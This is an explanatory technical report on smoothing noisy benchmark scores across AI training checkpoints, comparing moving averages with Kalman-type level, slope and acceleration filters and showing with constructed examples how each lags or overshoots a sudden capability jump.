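# Estimating capability trends across training checkpoints, and whether smoothed estimates lag sudden jumps

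## Checkpoint scores and the trend behind them

Developers save copies of an AI model, called checkpoints, during its training. They can test each checkpoint on the same benchmarks as a finished model (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule), so a training run with fifty checkpoints can yield fifty scores in order. Capability trend estimation uses these scores to estimate how capable the model is and how fast it is improving. The scores are noisy, so the usual methods smooth them. A smoothed estimate that relies on older scores can fall behind as the model improves, which is most worrying when the improvement is sudden.

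*MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes developers using checkpoint scores to compare training strategies, notice problems with the data or the training process during a run, and judge which model deserves further training. It is also common practice to keep the checkpoint with the highest validation score, according to *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025). This practice is biased when scores are noisy, because the highest of many noisy scores is probably high partly by luck.

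Suppose one checkpoint answers 50% of a benchmark's questions correctly and the next answers 54%. Whether this is progress depends on how much the score varies by chance between checkpoints. Nishida and colleagues followed a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and found that its multiple-choice score averaged 50.7% over the last fifth of its checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, so a 4-point rise is weak evidence of progress. Their average over all task categories had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, so a 4-point rise in that average would be very hard to attribute to chance. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, had a range of 1.7 points across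 the final 30 checkpoints of training for models with 1 billion parameters, which is less than half of a 4-point rise.

### Six scores and three questions

*State Estimation* (Li, 2026) defines three terms from control engineering that also apply to checkpoint scores. The state is the quantity we want to know, a measurement is an error-prone reading related to it, and estimation infers the state from measurements using a model of how the state evolves. For checkpoints, the state is the underlying capability and the scores are the measurements. Evaluation noise is variation in a score that does not reflect a change in underlying capability.

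Some of that noise comes from chance in the answers the model generates, and some comes from the model's weights. Wang and colleagues point out that a single checkpoint can catch the weights in a transient bad state, so that it performs poorly although training is going well. The dip in that checkpoint's performance is real, and it counts as noise only because the aim is to estimate capability at that stage of training. A developer who planned to release that checkpoint would have to take the dip into account.

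The table shows six evenly spaced checkpoints of an invented model whose underlying capability rises by exactly 2 points from each checkpoint to the next. The scores differ from the true level by a point or two. The last two columns are for the exponential moving average, which is worked out below.

| Checkpoint | Underlying capability | Score | Change in score | Moving average | Lag in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
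| 1 | 50 | 50 | – | 50.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 52 | 54 | +4 | 52.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 54 | 53 | −1 | 52.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 56 | 57 | +4 | 54.75 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 58 | 57 | 0 | 55.88 | 2.12 |
| 6 | 60 | 61 | +4 | 58.44 | 1.56 |

The latest score puts the model's current capability at 61, and a straight line fitted by least squares to all six scores puts it at 60.2. The true value is 60, so even the raw score estimates current capability fairly well.

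Raw scores give a poor estimate of how fast the model is improving. The true gain is 2 points at every checkpoint, but the measured changes are +4, −1, +4, 0 and +4, because each change includes the noise of two scores. The fitted line has a slope of 1.94 points per checkpoint. Estimating a rate takes more data than estimating a level, and anyone who relies on the last two scores will see the model alternately speeding up and stalling.

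The line forecasts a score of 62.1 for the seventh checkpoint. The true capability will be 62, but the score will include new noise, so even someone who knew the capability exactly would miss the score by a point or two. A single missed forecast is therefore weak evidence that the estimate was wrong. But it is also the first sign of a jump, which makes a jump hard to recognize at first.

### The exponential moving average

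An exponential moving average is a running average in which each older score counts for a fixed fraction less than the one after it. The update is

new average = old average + α × (newest score − old average),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. It is the method's gain, the fraction of a surprise in the newest score that passes into the estimate. With α = ½, the average starts at the first score, 50. The second score is 54, four points higher, so the average moves up two, to 52. The third score is 53 and the average moves to 52.5. The fourth is 57, which gives 54.75, and so on down the table. From the third checkpoint on, the average is below the true capability every time.

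Bad luck in the noise is not the cause. Feed in the true values instead (50, 52, 54, 56, 58, 60) and the average runs 50, 51, 52.5, 54.25, 56.13, 58.06. It trails by 1 point, then 1.5, then 1.75, and the gap creeps up towards 2. The reason is short. Call the slope b. Between one checkpoint and the next the gap widens by b, and then the update closes a fraction α of it:

new gap = (1 − α) × (old gap + b).

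The gap levels off at b(1 − α)/α, where the old and new gaps are equal. That is one checkpoint's worth of progress (2 points) with α = ½, four checkpoints' worth (8 points) with α = 0.2, and nine (18 points) with α = 0.1. An exponential moving average therefore trails even a perfectly steady rise for as long as the rise lasts.

In return, the developer gets less noise. If the errors in the scores are independent, with variance R, the noise variance of the average settles at αR/(2 − α). The noise's standard deviation falls to 58% of the raw score's at α = ½, to 33% at α = 0.2 and to 23% at α = 0.1. No value of α gives both little noise and little lag. Forecasts lag further behind than estimates of the present level, because the method has no slope to project. It uses its current value as the forecast for the next checkpoint, which on a steady rise is eventually too low by b/α, or 4 points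 at α = ½.

Tracking the slope as well as the level removes this particular lag. A filter that does this is called a constant-velocity filter, although, as *Kinematic Single Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Baselines and Applications with the NGSIM Dataset* (2019) explains, the velocity is only nearly constant, and the acceleration is modeled as zero-mean random noise.

Wang and colleagues make the same complaint about the simple moving average, which weights all scores in a window equally. When a model improves rapidly, the older, lower scores make the average understate its present ability. They prefer to average the weights of the last few checkpoints and test the merged model. In their example, the merged model beats the average of the separate scores and can even beat the best single checkpoint in the window. Merging therefore raises the curve, but it is harder to tell whether it also reduces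 the lag. Nishida and colleagues derive that, to a first approximation, a merged model scores about the same as the average of the separate scores. If that held during a steep rise, the merged model's scores would lag too.

Lag isn't harmful in every use, though. Heineman and colleagues tried to predict which of two partly trained models would rank higher at the end of training, and an exponential moving average of the training curve predicted this better than single checkpoints at almost any stage. This makes sense if the two models improve at similar rates, because both averages then trail by about the same amount and the order stays the same. Sometimes lag is even useful. In *Curriculum-Based Adversarial Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Quad-Copter Landing* (2026), training moves to a harder stage when an average of the success rate passes 0.6 and moves back when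 it drops below 0.3. The average is designed to rise slowly and fall quickly, so that a lucky streak cannot move training to a harder stage.

### Jumps and slope changes

A jump is a change of level between neighbouring checkpoints that is large relative to the usual trend. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of improvement, with or without a jump. The examples of each have six checkpoints, and in both the first three true values are 50, 52 and 54. In the jump example, the model gains 6 points on top of the usual 2 at the fourth checkpoint, then continues to gain 2 per checkpoint. In the slope-change example, it gains 4 points per checkpoint from the fourth onward. The lags are for the moving average with α = ½ and no noise.

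| Checkpoint | Jump: capability | Jump: lag | Slope change: capability | Slope change: lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54 | 1.50 | 54 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 62 | 4.75 | 58 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 64 | 3.38 | 62 | 3.38 |
| 6 | 66 | 2.69 | 66 | 3.69 |
| Much later | – | 2.00 | – | 4.00 |

After the jump, the lag is largest at first and then shrinks, because each update halves what remains of the extra 6 points. After the slope change, the lag starts small and grows to a new permanent value. The two lags are identical at the fifth checkpoint, so you can't distinguish a jump from a slope change using a single lag figure. At the sixth checkpoint the two models are equally capable, but one will reach 68 at the next checkpoint and the other 70.

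Noise also makes the first score after the change ambiguous. A score of 62 at the fourth checkpoint could be the jump, the slope change plus 4 points of noise, or the original steady trend plus 6 points of noise. The larger the noise typically is, the more plausible the steady trend becomes. Distinguishing the jump from the slope change requires later scores.

The estimates so far have come from a filter, which uses only the scores available at the time. A smoother also uses later scores. The simplest one replaces each score with the average of itself and its two neighbours. On the original six scores, this gives 54.67 for the third checkpoint, close to the true 54. On a steady rise it has no systematic lag, because the higher neighbour balances the lower one. But it can't estimate the sixth checkpoint until the seventh score arrives, and it spreads a jump over the checkpoints before and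 after it. In the noise-free jump version, it puts the third checkpoint at (52 + 54 + 62)/3 = 56, two points above the truth, so the gain seems to begin before it happened. Published training curves are often labelled "smoothed" with no indication of the kind of averaging used. If the averaging included later scores, the curve can appear to show an early warning that wasn't available at the time.

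### What goes on the horizontal axis

A slope is measured in points per unit of training, and the choice of unit can change the conclusion. Within a run, the usual units are training steps (each one update of the weights) and tokens (the fragments of text the model has processed). In Wang and colleagues' main set-up, a step covers 16 million tokens, and the checkpoints in their merging tests are 12.5 billion tokens apart, or roughly 780 steps. Heineman and colleagues used checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter model spaced 1,000 steps apart. A slope of two points per checkpoint would therefore refer to a different amount of training in each case.

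A score curve has the same shape whether it is plotted against steps or tokens, as long as every step covers the same number of tokens. If the developers double the batch size (the number of tokens per step) halfway through training, a curve that is straight against tokens becomes twice as steep against steps from that point. A filter run on steps would then show a change in slope caused entirely by the choice of axis.

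Whether a model's improvement is accelerating depends on whether it is measured against tokens or the logarithm of compute. Suppose a model of fixed size has six checkpoints, spaced evenly from 100 to 600 billion tokens, and gains 2 points between each one and the next. Compute grows roughly in proportion to tokens, so it doubles over the first interval but grows by a factor of only 1.2 over the last. The gain therefore rises from 2 points per doubling of compute to about 7.6, even though the gain per token is constant. Conversely, a constant gain per doubling would be a slowdown when measured against tokens.

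Calendar time is the natural axis for a release series, meaning the scores of successive released models. Such a series is much coarser and less uniform than the checkpoints of one run, and its spacing depends on when companies choose to publish. Calendar time is a poor axis within a single run, because a week of broken hardware would appear as a week without progress.

Unequal spacing between checkpoints distorts a slope even on the right axis. If the fifth checkpoint were missing, the scores would go from 57 to 61, which looks like a gain of 4 points per checkpoint but is really 2, because two intervals passed. A filter that tracks slope can allow for this by multiplying the slope by the elapsed interval when it predicts the next level. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) uses such a filter, with a time step, to test whether a drone's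 reward curve has gone flat. The exponential moving average has no time step, so its α has to be adjusted by hand. For example, a weight of 0.5 for one interval becomes 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 for two.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Arithmetic on constructed examples, like the six scores, shows exactly what a method does with a given input, but not whether real training produces such inputs. Measurements within one training run include real noise and real jumps under fairly uniform conditions, though each run covers only one model. Most people care most about trends across released models, which rest on few points, from models that differ in size, design and often in how they were tested.

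The closest thing to direct evidence on filters comes from within training runs. In *Kalman Meets Curriculum*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) used a Kalman filter to track how often a language model solves each practice problem during reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts). A Kalman filter is a standard estimator that weights each new result according to the assumed noise and the assumed rate of change. On a mathematics dataset, its predictions missed the observed success rates by about 0.15 on average, compared with about 0.40 for a method that treats each problem's success rate as fixed and discounts old results.

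The improvement is large, and an error of 0.15 may be close to the best possible. The model made eight attempts per problem, and for a problem it solves half the time, eight attempts would leave an average error of about 0.14 even if the true rate were known. However, the comparison doesn't cleanly test tracking, because the rival method adds its own randomness to its predictions. Zhu and colleagues' filter also tracks only the level, not its slope or acceleration.

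*Long Short-Term Memory Kalman Filters* (2017) compares constant-velocity and constant-acceleration Kalman filters with an exponential moving average at estimating the positions of people, cameras and objects from images. For language models, repeated searches of the preprint literature found no published test comparing constant-velocity and acceleration-aware filters on benchmark scores from checkpoints, so that comparison has to rest on calculated examples.

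## A constant-velocity filter on a training curve, and its response to a jump

The closest published example of a level-and-slope filter on a training curve comes from drone racing. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* trains a neural network by reinforcement learning in 96 simulated environments at once, each with its own racetrack. The researchers wanted their training program to automatically replace tracks on which the network had stopped improving, since more practice there teaches it little. To detect this, they used two tests of whether a track's reward curve had gone flat, one of which was a Kalman filter. They did not use a fixed reward threshold because rewards have different scales on different tracks, and finding the best achievable reward for each track would take too much computation.

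### Testing a reward curve for a plateau

The filter assumes that the reward curve behaves like this:

new level = old level + Δt × old slope + level noise

new slope = old slope + slope noise

measured reward = level + measurement noise

Here Δt is the time between measurements. Li calls the rule for how a state evolves a system model. In Li's example, an aeroplane that was in Shanghai an hour ago could now be anywhere in east Asia, but if we also know that it has been flying west, it is probably near Wuhan. Similarly, the slope of a training curve helps predict the value at the next measurement.

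After each measurement the filter has an estimate of the slope, μ, and a standard deviation for the error in that estimate, σ. The researchers treat the true slope as normally distributed with these values and compute the probability that it lies within a tolerance ε of zero:

p = Φ((ε − μ)/σ) − Φ((−ε − μ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. They set ε to 0.01. These are the probabilities for some invented values of μ and σ:

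| Estimated slope μ | Standard deviation σ | Probability of a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 95% |
| 0 | 0.05 | 16% |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 2% |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 13% |

A low probability can therefore mean that the network is still improving, or just that the filter's estimate of the slope is too uncertain. With σ = 0.05, an estimated slope of zero and one of three times the tolerance give almost the same probability.

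At every training iteration, the program replaces each track with probability p, generating a new one in its place. Replacement doesn't require p to reach a threshold, so a track with a small p is still likely to be replaced over many iterations. If p stays at 2%, the track will last 50 iterations on average.

The researchers rejected reward thresholds because tracks differ in reward scale, but their slope tolerance of 0.01 has the same weakness because it is also in units of reward. Doubling all the rewards on a track would double its slope, so the same learning progress would look less like a plateau.

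To test whether the timing of replacements mattered, the researchers compared four training set-ups, all without their usual penalty on large weights. They averaged each network's scores over 40 racetracks. The score for a track was one divided by the network's fastest lap time, or zero if it failed. With no replacement, the best average score was 0.1004. Random replacement lowered it by 2.96%, while replacement guided by the Kalman filter raised it by 10.27% and replacement guided by the other plateau test raised it by 10.29%. All four results are the best scores reached during training, so luck probably inflates them somewhat.

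The random set-up is a useful control, and its results suggest that new tracks help only if they arrive at the right time. But the study gives the number of replacements only for the two plateau tests (about 3,000 each, or roughly 31 per environment), so random replacement may also have happened more or less often than replacement in those tests.

The tie between the two tests matters more to anyone choosing a filter. The rival test computes Spearman's rank correlation between a track's last 600 rewards and their order in time, and treats a correlation near zero as a plateau. It has no system model and doesn't estimate the slope in reward units. The study therefore gives no reason to prefer a Kalman filter to a simple statistic on a long window for detecting plateaus.

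Neither test checks for jumps. A sudden gain would appear in the Kalman test as a steep slope, which lowers p and keeps the track in training for longer. To work out how quickly the filter would respond to a jump, we need its equations and its noise variances, but the study does not report the variances.

### Predict, compare, correct

At each checkpoint, a Kalman filter predicts the score, compares the prediction with the actual score, and corrects its estimates by a fraction of the difference. It also keeps track of how large its errors are likely to be, which determines the fraction.

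Blair's *Fixed-Gain, Two-Stage Estimators for Tracking Maneuvering Targets* (1992) describes this for radar tracking, where the level is a target's position and the slope is its velocity. The only process noise in his model is a random change in the slope between measurements. This change has variance Q and is spread evenly over the interval, so if one checkpoint is the unit of time, half of the change is added to the level by the next measurement. The filter needs five numbers: the level, the slope, the variance P of the level's error, the variance S of the slope's error, and the covariance C between the two errors.

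In this example, a filter estimates a model's level at 60 and its slope at 2 points per checkpoint. The evaluation noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, so its variance is R = 4. The filter assumes that random changes in the slope add variance Q = 0.24 per checkpoint. After the latest update, the level estimate has variance P = 2, the slope estimate has variance S = 0.57, and their covariance is C = 0.69.

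The predicted level is 60 + 2 = 62, and the predicted slope is still 2. The prediction is less certain than the estimate it came from, because the slope may have been wrong and may since have changed:

new P = P + 2C + S + Q/4 = 4.0

new C = C + S + Q/2 = 1.37

new S = S + Q = 0.80

The next checkpoint scores 65, so the residual (the score minus the prediction) is 3 points. The residual's expected variance is the variance of the prediction plus the variance of the evaluation noise, 4 + 4 = 8. That gives a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so residuals of this size are common.

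For the correction, the filter computes a gain for the level and another for the slope:

α = P/(P + R) = 4/8 = 0.5

β = C/(P + R) = 1.37/8 = 0.17

The level becomes 62 + 0.5 × 3 = 63.5, and the slope becomes 2 + 0.17 × 3 = 2.5. The evaluation measured only the level, but the filter can also update the slope because of the covariance between the two. If the prediction was too low, one likely reason is that the slope was too low. A single residual can't separate an error in the level from an error in the slope, so the filter uses it to correct both, in proportions fixed before the score arrived.

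The correction also reduces the uncertainty. P falls to (1 − α) × 4 = 2, C falls to (1 − α) × 1.37 = 0.69, and S falls by β × 1.37 to 0.57. These are the values we started with, so every later cycle will have the same two gains.

### Fixed gains

Blair notes that the gains settle in this way when the noise variances and the spacing of the measurements stay constant. The Kalman filter then reduces to a very simple procedure, which engineers call an alpha-beta filter:

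predicted level = level + slope

residual = score − predicted level

new level = predicted level + α × residual

new slope = slope + β × residual

We can find the relation between α and β by requiring only that the uncertainty repeat from one cycle to the next. The residual has variance D = P + R. The definitions of the gains give P = αD and C = βD just before a correction, so R = (1 − α)D.

Each correction takes β²D off the slope variance, and each prediction adds Q. These must balance, so Q = β²D, and dividing by R gives

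Q/R = β²/(1 − α).

The covariance loses αβD in the correction and regains S + Q/2 in the prediction, so S = αβD − β²D/2 after a correction. The level variance loses α²D and regains 2C + S + Q/4. Setting these equal, with C = (1 − α)βD, leaves

β²/4 − (2 − α)β + α² = 0,

and the solution that gives a stable filter is

β = 2(2 − α) − 4√(1 − α).

Both gains therefore depend only on the ratio Q/R. In *The Tracking Index* (1984), Kalata used a ratio of this kind, process uncertainty over measurement uncertainty, as the only parameter that sets the gains. To get α from Q/R, let λ = √(Q/R) and c = 1 + λ/4. Then α = 1 − (c − √(c² − 1))².

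For α = 0.5, β is 0.172 and λ is 0.243. For α = 0.2, β is 0.022 and λ is 0.025. With evaluation noise of 2 points, the first setting corresponds to a slope, in points per checkpoint, that typically changes by about 0.5 between consecutive checkpoints, and the second to one that changes by about 0.05. How to choose these values from measured noise depends on the language-model checkpoints, but moving α from 0.5 to 0.2 means assuming that slope changes are almost ten times smaller.

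In Blair's formula, λ also grows with the square of the time between measurements, because an acceleration has longer to act. If a developer with α = 0.2 starts testing only every second checkpoint, λ quadruples and the matching α rises to 0.36. If the spacing is uneven, no single α matches, so the developer would have to run the full recursion.

The gains also take time to settle. For the first few scores Blair suggests larger gains, which reproduce a least-squares line through all the scores so far. At the nth score they are

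level gain = 2(2n − 1)/(n(n + 1)), slope gain = 6/(n(n + 1)),

until each falls to its settled value. Two scores give gains of 1 and 1, so the line passes through both of them. A filter with α = 0.5 reaches its settled level gain at the seventh score, but one with α = 0.2 needs nineteen. In a run with fifty checkpoints that is more than a third of the run, and a jump during this period meets a more responsive filter than the same jump later.

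### Why a steady rise leaves no lasting lag

Unlike the exponential moving average, the constant-velocity filter can follow a steady rise with no residual, because its prediction includes the slope. If it trailed the rise by a constant amount, the positive residual at each checkpoint would increase the slope estimate. The predictions would then climb faster and faster, so the lag could not stay constant. The slope estimate settles only when the residual is zero.

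For example, the moving average with α = 0.5 settles 2 points behind the noise-free rise 50, 52, 54 and so on. A constant-velocity filter with the same α that starts at 50 with a slope of zero trails by 1.00, 1.33, 1.26, 1.02, 0.72, 0.44, 0.23 and 0.09 points, and the lag is gone by the ninth score. If the slope keeps rising, a lag remains, which is why some filters also track acceleration.

*FIBER* (Dm, Do and colleagues, 2026) uses the same filter within training because of this advantage. The paper deals with differentially private training, which adds random noise to the gradients (the directions in which training adjusts the weights) to protect individual training examples. The filter smooths out some of that noise and can follow a drifting gradient.

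### A 20-point jump

Suppose a model's score has been flat for a long time, then jumps by 20 points at one checkpoint and stays there. In this constructed example the scores contain no error, so everything in the table comes from the filter. All levels are in points above the old score, and checkpoint 1 is the first one after the jump.

With α = 0.5, the filter predicts 0 at checkpoint 1, but the score is 20. It adds half of the residual to the level, which becomes 10, and 17% to the slope, which becomes 3.4. At checkpoint 2, the prediction is 13.4 and the residual is 6.6, so the level rises to 16.7 and the slope to 4.6. At checkpoint 3, the prediction is 21.3, above the true score of 20. The filter corrects only half of this excess, so the estimate is 20.6.

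| Checkpoint | α = 0.5: level | α = 0.5: slope | α = 0.5: forecast for next checkpoint | α = 0.2: level | α = 0.2: slope | α = 0.2: forecast for next checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 3.4 | 13.4 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 4.6 | 21.3 | 7.6 | 0.8 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 20.6 | 4.3 | 25.0 | 10.7 | 1.1 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 3.5 | 26.0 | 13.4 | 1.2 | 14.6 |
| 5 | 23.0 | 2.5 | 25.4 | 15.7 | 1.4 | 17.1 |
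| 6 | 22.7 | 1.5 | 24.3 | 17.6 | 1.4 | 19.1 |
| 7 | 22.1 | 0.8 | 22.9 | 19.3 | 1.4 | 20.7 |
| 8 | 21.5 | 0.3 | 21.8 | 20.6 | 1.4 | 22.0 |
| 10 | 20.4 | −0.2 | 20.3 | 22.4 | 1.3 | 23.7 |
| 15 | 19.9 | −0.1 | 19.8 | 23.7 | 0.8 | 24.6 |

The errors would be the same if the model had been improving steadily before and after the jump instead of starting flat, because the filter is linear and has no lasting lag on a steady rise. A jump half as large would produce errors half as large, and noise in the scores would add further errors.

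The smoothed estimate lags the jump, and the gain α determines for how long. The estimate passes 18 points, 90% of the jump, at the third checkpoint with α = 0.5 and at the seventh with α = 0.2.

Most of the constant-velocity filter's speed advantage over an exponential moving average with the same α disappears once we account for noise. The moving average reaches 18 points at the fourth checkpoint with α = 0.5 and at the eleventh with α = 0.2. With α = 0.5, the constant-velocity filter leaves 64% of the standard deviation of the evaluation noise in its level estimate, against 58% for the moving average. With α = 0.2, the figures are 39% and 33%. If we raise the moving average's gain until it passes the same amount of noise as the constant-velocity filter, it reaches 18 points at the third and eighth checkpoints instead. Tracking the slope therefore gains almost nothing for an isolated jump,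 but it helps when the model is also improving steadily.

### The jump as a false slope

With α = 0.5, the level estimate first lags the jump, then overshoots it by 3 points because the filter treats part of the one-time gain as a lasting trend. The estimated slope reaches 4.6 points per checkpoint, although the true slope is zero at every checkpoint in the table.

The error is much larger in long forecasts. At checkpoint 2, a forecast for five checkpoints later would be 16.7 + 5 × 4.6, or about 40 points above the old score, when the model will still be only 20 points above it. If the jump were from 70% to 90% on a benchmark, the filter would forecast almost 110%, because it doesn't account for the maximum score.

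With α = 0.2, the false slope is smaller but lasts longer. It peaks at 1.4 points per checkpoint at checkpoint 7 and stays above 1 point per checkpoint from checkpoint 3 to checkpoint 13. At checkpoint 7, the level estimate is 19.3 and looks nearly right, so a developer who checked only the level would conclude that the filter had caught up. The estimate then climbs to 23.7 at checkpoint 15 and doesn't stay within a point of the true level until checkpoint 28, compared with checkpoint 9 for α = 0.5.

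No choice of gains can remove the overshoot. A steady rise of one point per checkpoint is equivalent to a one-point jump at every checkpoint. Because the filter is linear, its lag on the steady rise is the sum of the errors left over from all of those jumps. For that lag to settle at zero, the errors after a single jump must add up to zero, so the estimate's early shortfall must be offset by an equal total overshoot later.

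After the 20-point jump, the estimate with α = 0.5 falls short by a total of 13.3 points over the first two checkpoints, and it then has to run too high for long enough to cancel that shortfall. With α = 0.2 the shortfalls over the first seven checkpoints add up to 51.8 points, so the overshoot has far more to cancel. For the moving average, the errors after a jump all have the same sign and add up to its lag on a steady rise. The argument applies to any linear filter with fixed weights that follows a steady rise without lag, including a straight line fitted to the most recent scores. A linear filter with fixed weights therefore either lags on a steady rise or overshoots after a jump.

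### How much of the surprise should go into the slope

The formula for β follows from Blair's assumption that all process noise comes from acceleration. Under that assumption, whenever the level departs from its predicted path, the slope changes by twice as much. The model doesn't allow the level to jump on its own, so the filter treats an isolated jump as a change in slope.

In the agile-flight study, the level and the slope instead have separate noises, so the level can shift while the slope stays the same. The same balancing argument then gives different gains. For example, if the noise variances for the level and the slope are 0.35R and 0.005R, α is still 0.5 but β is only 0.05.

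Dm and colleagues instead set β equal to α so that they have only one setting to tune, and they acknowledge that this generally does not match the optimal gains. The table gives the responses to the 20-point jump, with α = 0.5 in every row. The fourth column is for a separate noise-free case in which the slope changes once and permanently.

| Slope gain β | Highest level estimate | Steepest false slope | Share of a true slope change in the estimate after five checkpoints | Noise left in the level (share of standard deviation) |
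|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (moving average) | approaches 20 | none | none | 58% |
| 0.05 | 21.3 | 1.6 | 36% | 60% |
| 0.17 | 23.0 | 4.6 | 91% | 64% |
| 0.50 | 25.0 | 10.0 | 113% | 77% |

A low β gives much better forecasts after a jump, but it makes the filter slow to adjust to a real slope change. With β = 0.05, the slope estimate has covered only about a third of the change after five checkpoints at the new rate. No single β is best for both cases, so a developer should choose a low value if they expect abrupt gains followed by the old rate of improvement, and a higher one if they expect lasting changes in that rate.

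Setting the level and slope gains equal looks like a poor choice for checkpoint scores. The false slope reaches 10 points per checkpoint, half the size of the jump. Smoothing also leaves at least half of the noise variance, according to the formula that Dm and colleagues derive, however small the shared gain is, because the slope gain is too large relative to the level gain. At their default gain of 0.9, 85% of the variance remains.

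### The uncertainty does not respond to the jump

A Kalman filter produces a standard deviation with each estimate, but a jump in the scores does not increase it. P, C and S depend only on Q, R and the number and spacing of the measurements, not on the scores themselves.

Suppose the developer has set the filter for evaluation noise of 2 points. With α = 0.5, it reports a standard deviation of 1.4 points for the level, since Blair shows that the settled variance is αR. At the first checkpoint after the jump, the level error is 10 points, seven times the reported standard deviation. The reported standard deviation of the slope is 0.75, and the slope error at the second checkpoint is six times that. With α = 0.2, the first level error is 18 times its reported standard deviation, and the largest slope error is about 10 times its own. The setting that smooths more also understates its error more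 after a jump, because a small α comes from assuming that the slope hardly ever changes.

The same problem would affect a plateau test like the one for the drones. Two checkpoints after the jump, the curve is perfectly flat, but with α = 0.5 the filter's slope estimate is 4.6, with a standard deviation of 0.75. The formula for p would put the probability of a plateau at practically zero.

This is consistent with the usual description of the Kalman filter as optimal. According to Blair, the filter has the smallest mean squared error of any estimator if the noises are Gaussian and the model is right, and it is still the best linear estimator if the noises are not Gaussian. A curve that is smooth apart from a rare large jump is very far from Gaussian, so a nonlinear method can do better. The obvious candidate is one that treats a residual of 20 points differently from a residual of 2, for example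 by raising an alarm.

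## Acceleration-aware filters and alarms for jumps

One way to improve on a filter that tracks only level and slope is to track acceleration as well, so that the filter can follow a curve that bends. Another is to keep the simple filter and check its residuals for anomalies. Checking the residuals works much better for sudden jumps.

### The lag under steady acceleration

Suppose a model's slope rises by the same amount a at every checkpoint. A constant-velocity filter can keep up only if its slope estimate also rises by a each time. The slope estimate changes by β times the residual, so the residual has to settle at a/β. The correction then removes a fraction α of that residual, which leaves a lag of

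(1 − α)a/β.

With a = 0.1, the lag is 3.6 points for α = 0.2 and 0.3 points for α = 0.5. For α = 0.2, the slope estimate is also 0.85 points per checkpoint too low, so a forecast three checkpoints ahead is 6.6 points too low.

Li requires a state to contain enough information to determine how it will evolve. Level and slope meet this requirement on a straight line but not on a curve, where predicting the next slope also takes the acceleration. An acceleration-aware filter adds it as a third quantity. With one checkpoint as the unit of time, the predictions are

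predicted level = level + slope + ½ × acceleration

predicted slope = slope + acceleration

predicted acceleration = acceleration.

The filter corrects the level and slope in the same way as the constant-velocity filter, and it uses a third gain, γ, for the acceleration:

new acceleration = predicted acceleration + γ × residual.

Blair derives the settled gains on the assumption that the acceleration changes by a random amount, with variance Q, between measurements. The formula for β is the same as for the constant-velocity filter, and the other two relations are

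γ = β²/(2α), Q/R = γ²/(1 − α).

For measurements spaced T apart, the slope gain is β/T and the acceleration gain is γ/T². Seta and Saho use the same convention in *Best-acceleration filter for moving object tracking*, but some texts write the acceleration gain as γ/(2T²), so their γ is twice as large for the same gain. Mixing the two conventions would double or halve the acceleration gain without causing an error message. Blair's worked example (α = 0.45, β = 0.13, γ = 0.02) is convenient for checking a program.

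### How long it takes to learn an acceleration

Tenne and Singh (2002), in *Characterizing Performance of alpha-beta-gamma Filters*, describe the three-gain filter as able to track a constant-acceleration target asymptotically. The lag of (1 − α)a/β therefore disappears eventually, but this can happen too late to be useful in a training run.

The table compares a constant-velocity filter with α = 0.2 and an acceleration-aware filter with α = 0.18. Both would leave 39% of the standard deviation of the evaluation noise in the level estimate, so neither responds faster because it smooths less. The model's capability is flat at first, and then its growth rate rises by 0.1 points per checkpoint at each checkpoint. The scores contain no noise.

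| Checkpoints since the acceleration began | Total gain in capability | Lag, constant-velocity | Lag, acceleration-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 45 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 80 | 3.6 | 1.1 |

The extra state gives no advantage for the first twenty checkpoints. By the time it clearly helps, the model has gained 45 points, and at this acceleration it would cover a 100-point scale in fewer than 45 checkpoints. A smaller acceleration could last longer, but the lag would shrink in proportion, leaving less lag to correct.

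With a larger gain, the filter estimates the acceleration sooner but with more noise. For evaluation noise of 2 points, Seta and Saho's variance formula gives the acceleration estimate a standard deviation of 0.004 at α = 0.18, 0.05 at α = 0.44 and 0.35 at α = 0.71. The last is more than three times the acceleration of 0.1 that we wanted to measure. Seta and Saho also show that the best gains for predicting acceleration differ from the best gains for predicting the level, so a developer who wants both has to compromise.

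The filter also takes longer to start. Blair's starting gains for three states give the same estimates as a least-squares parabola fitted to all the scores so far, and a parabola always fits the first three scores exactly. The level gain then falls slowly, to 0.44 at about the sixteenth score and 0.18 at about the forty-sixth, which is near the end of a fifty-checkpoint run.

### The 20-point jump again

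Kalata defined his noise ratio for both kinds of filter, so one way to compare them is at the same Q/R. In the acceleration-aware filter, however, Q describes changes in acceleration, which persist and build up, rather than changes in slope. The same ratio therefore describes a more changeable trend and produces larger gains. The value that gives α = 0.2 in the constant-velocity filter gives α = 0.44, β = 0.128 and γ = 0.019 in the acceleration-aware filter.

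These are the responses to the noise-free jump of 20 points from a flat curve. The forecasts are for three checkpoints ahead, when the true level will still be 20.

| Checkpoint | Constant-velocity: level | Constant-velocity: forecast | Acceleration-aware: level | Slope | Acceleration | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 8.8 | 2.6 | 0.37 | 18.2 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 9.9 | 15.3 | 4.0 | 0.53 | 29.7 |
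| 3 | 10.7 | 13.8 | 19.8 | 4.6 | 0.54 | 36.0 |
| 4 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 22.6 | 4.5 | 0.45 | 38.2 |
| 6 | 17.6 | 21.9 | 24.6 | 3.3 | 0.16 | 35.2 |
| 8 | 20.6 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 1.5 | −0.12 | 28.0 |
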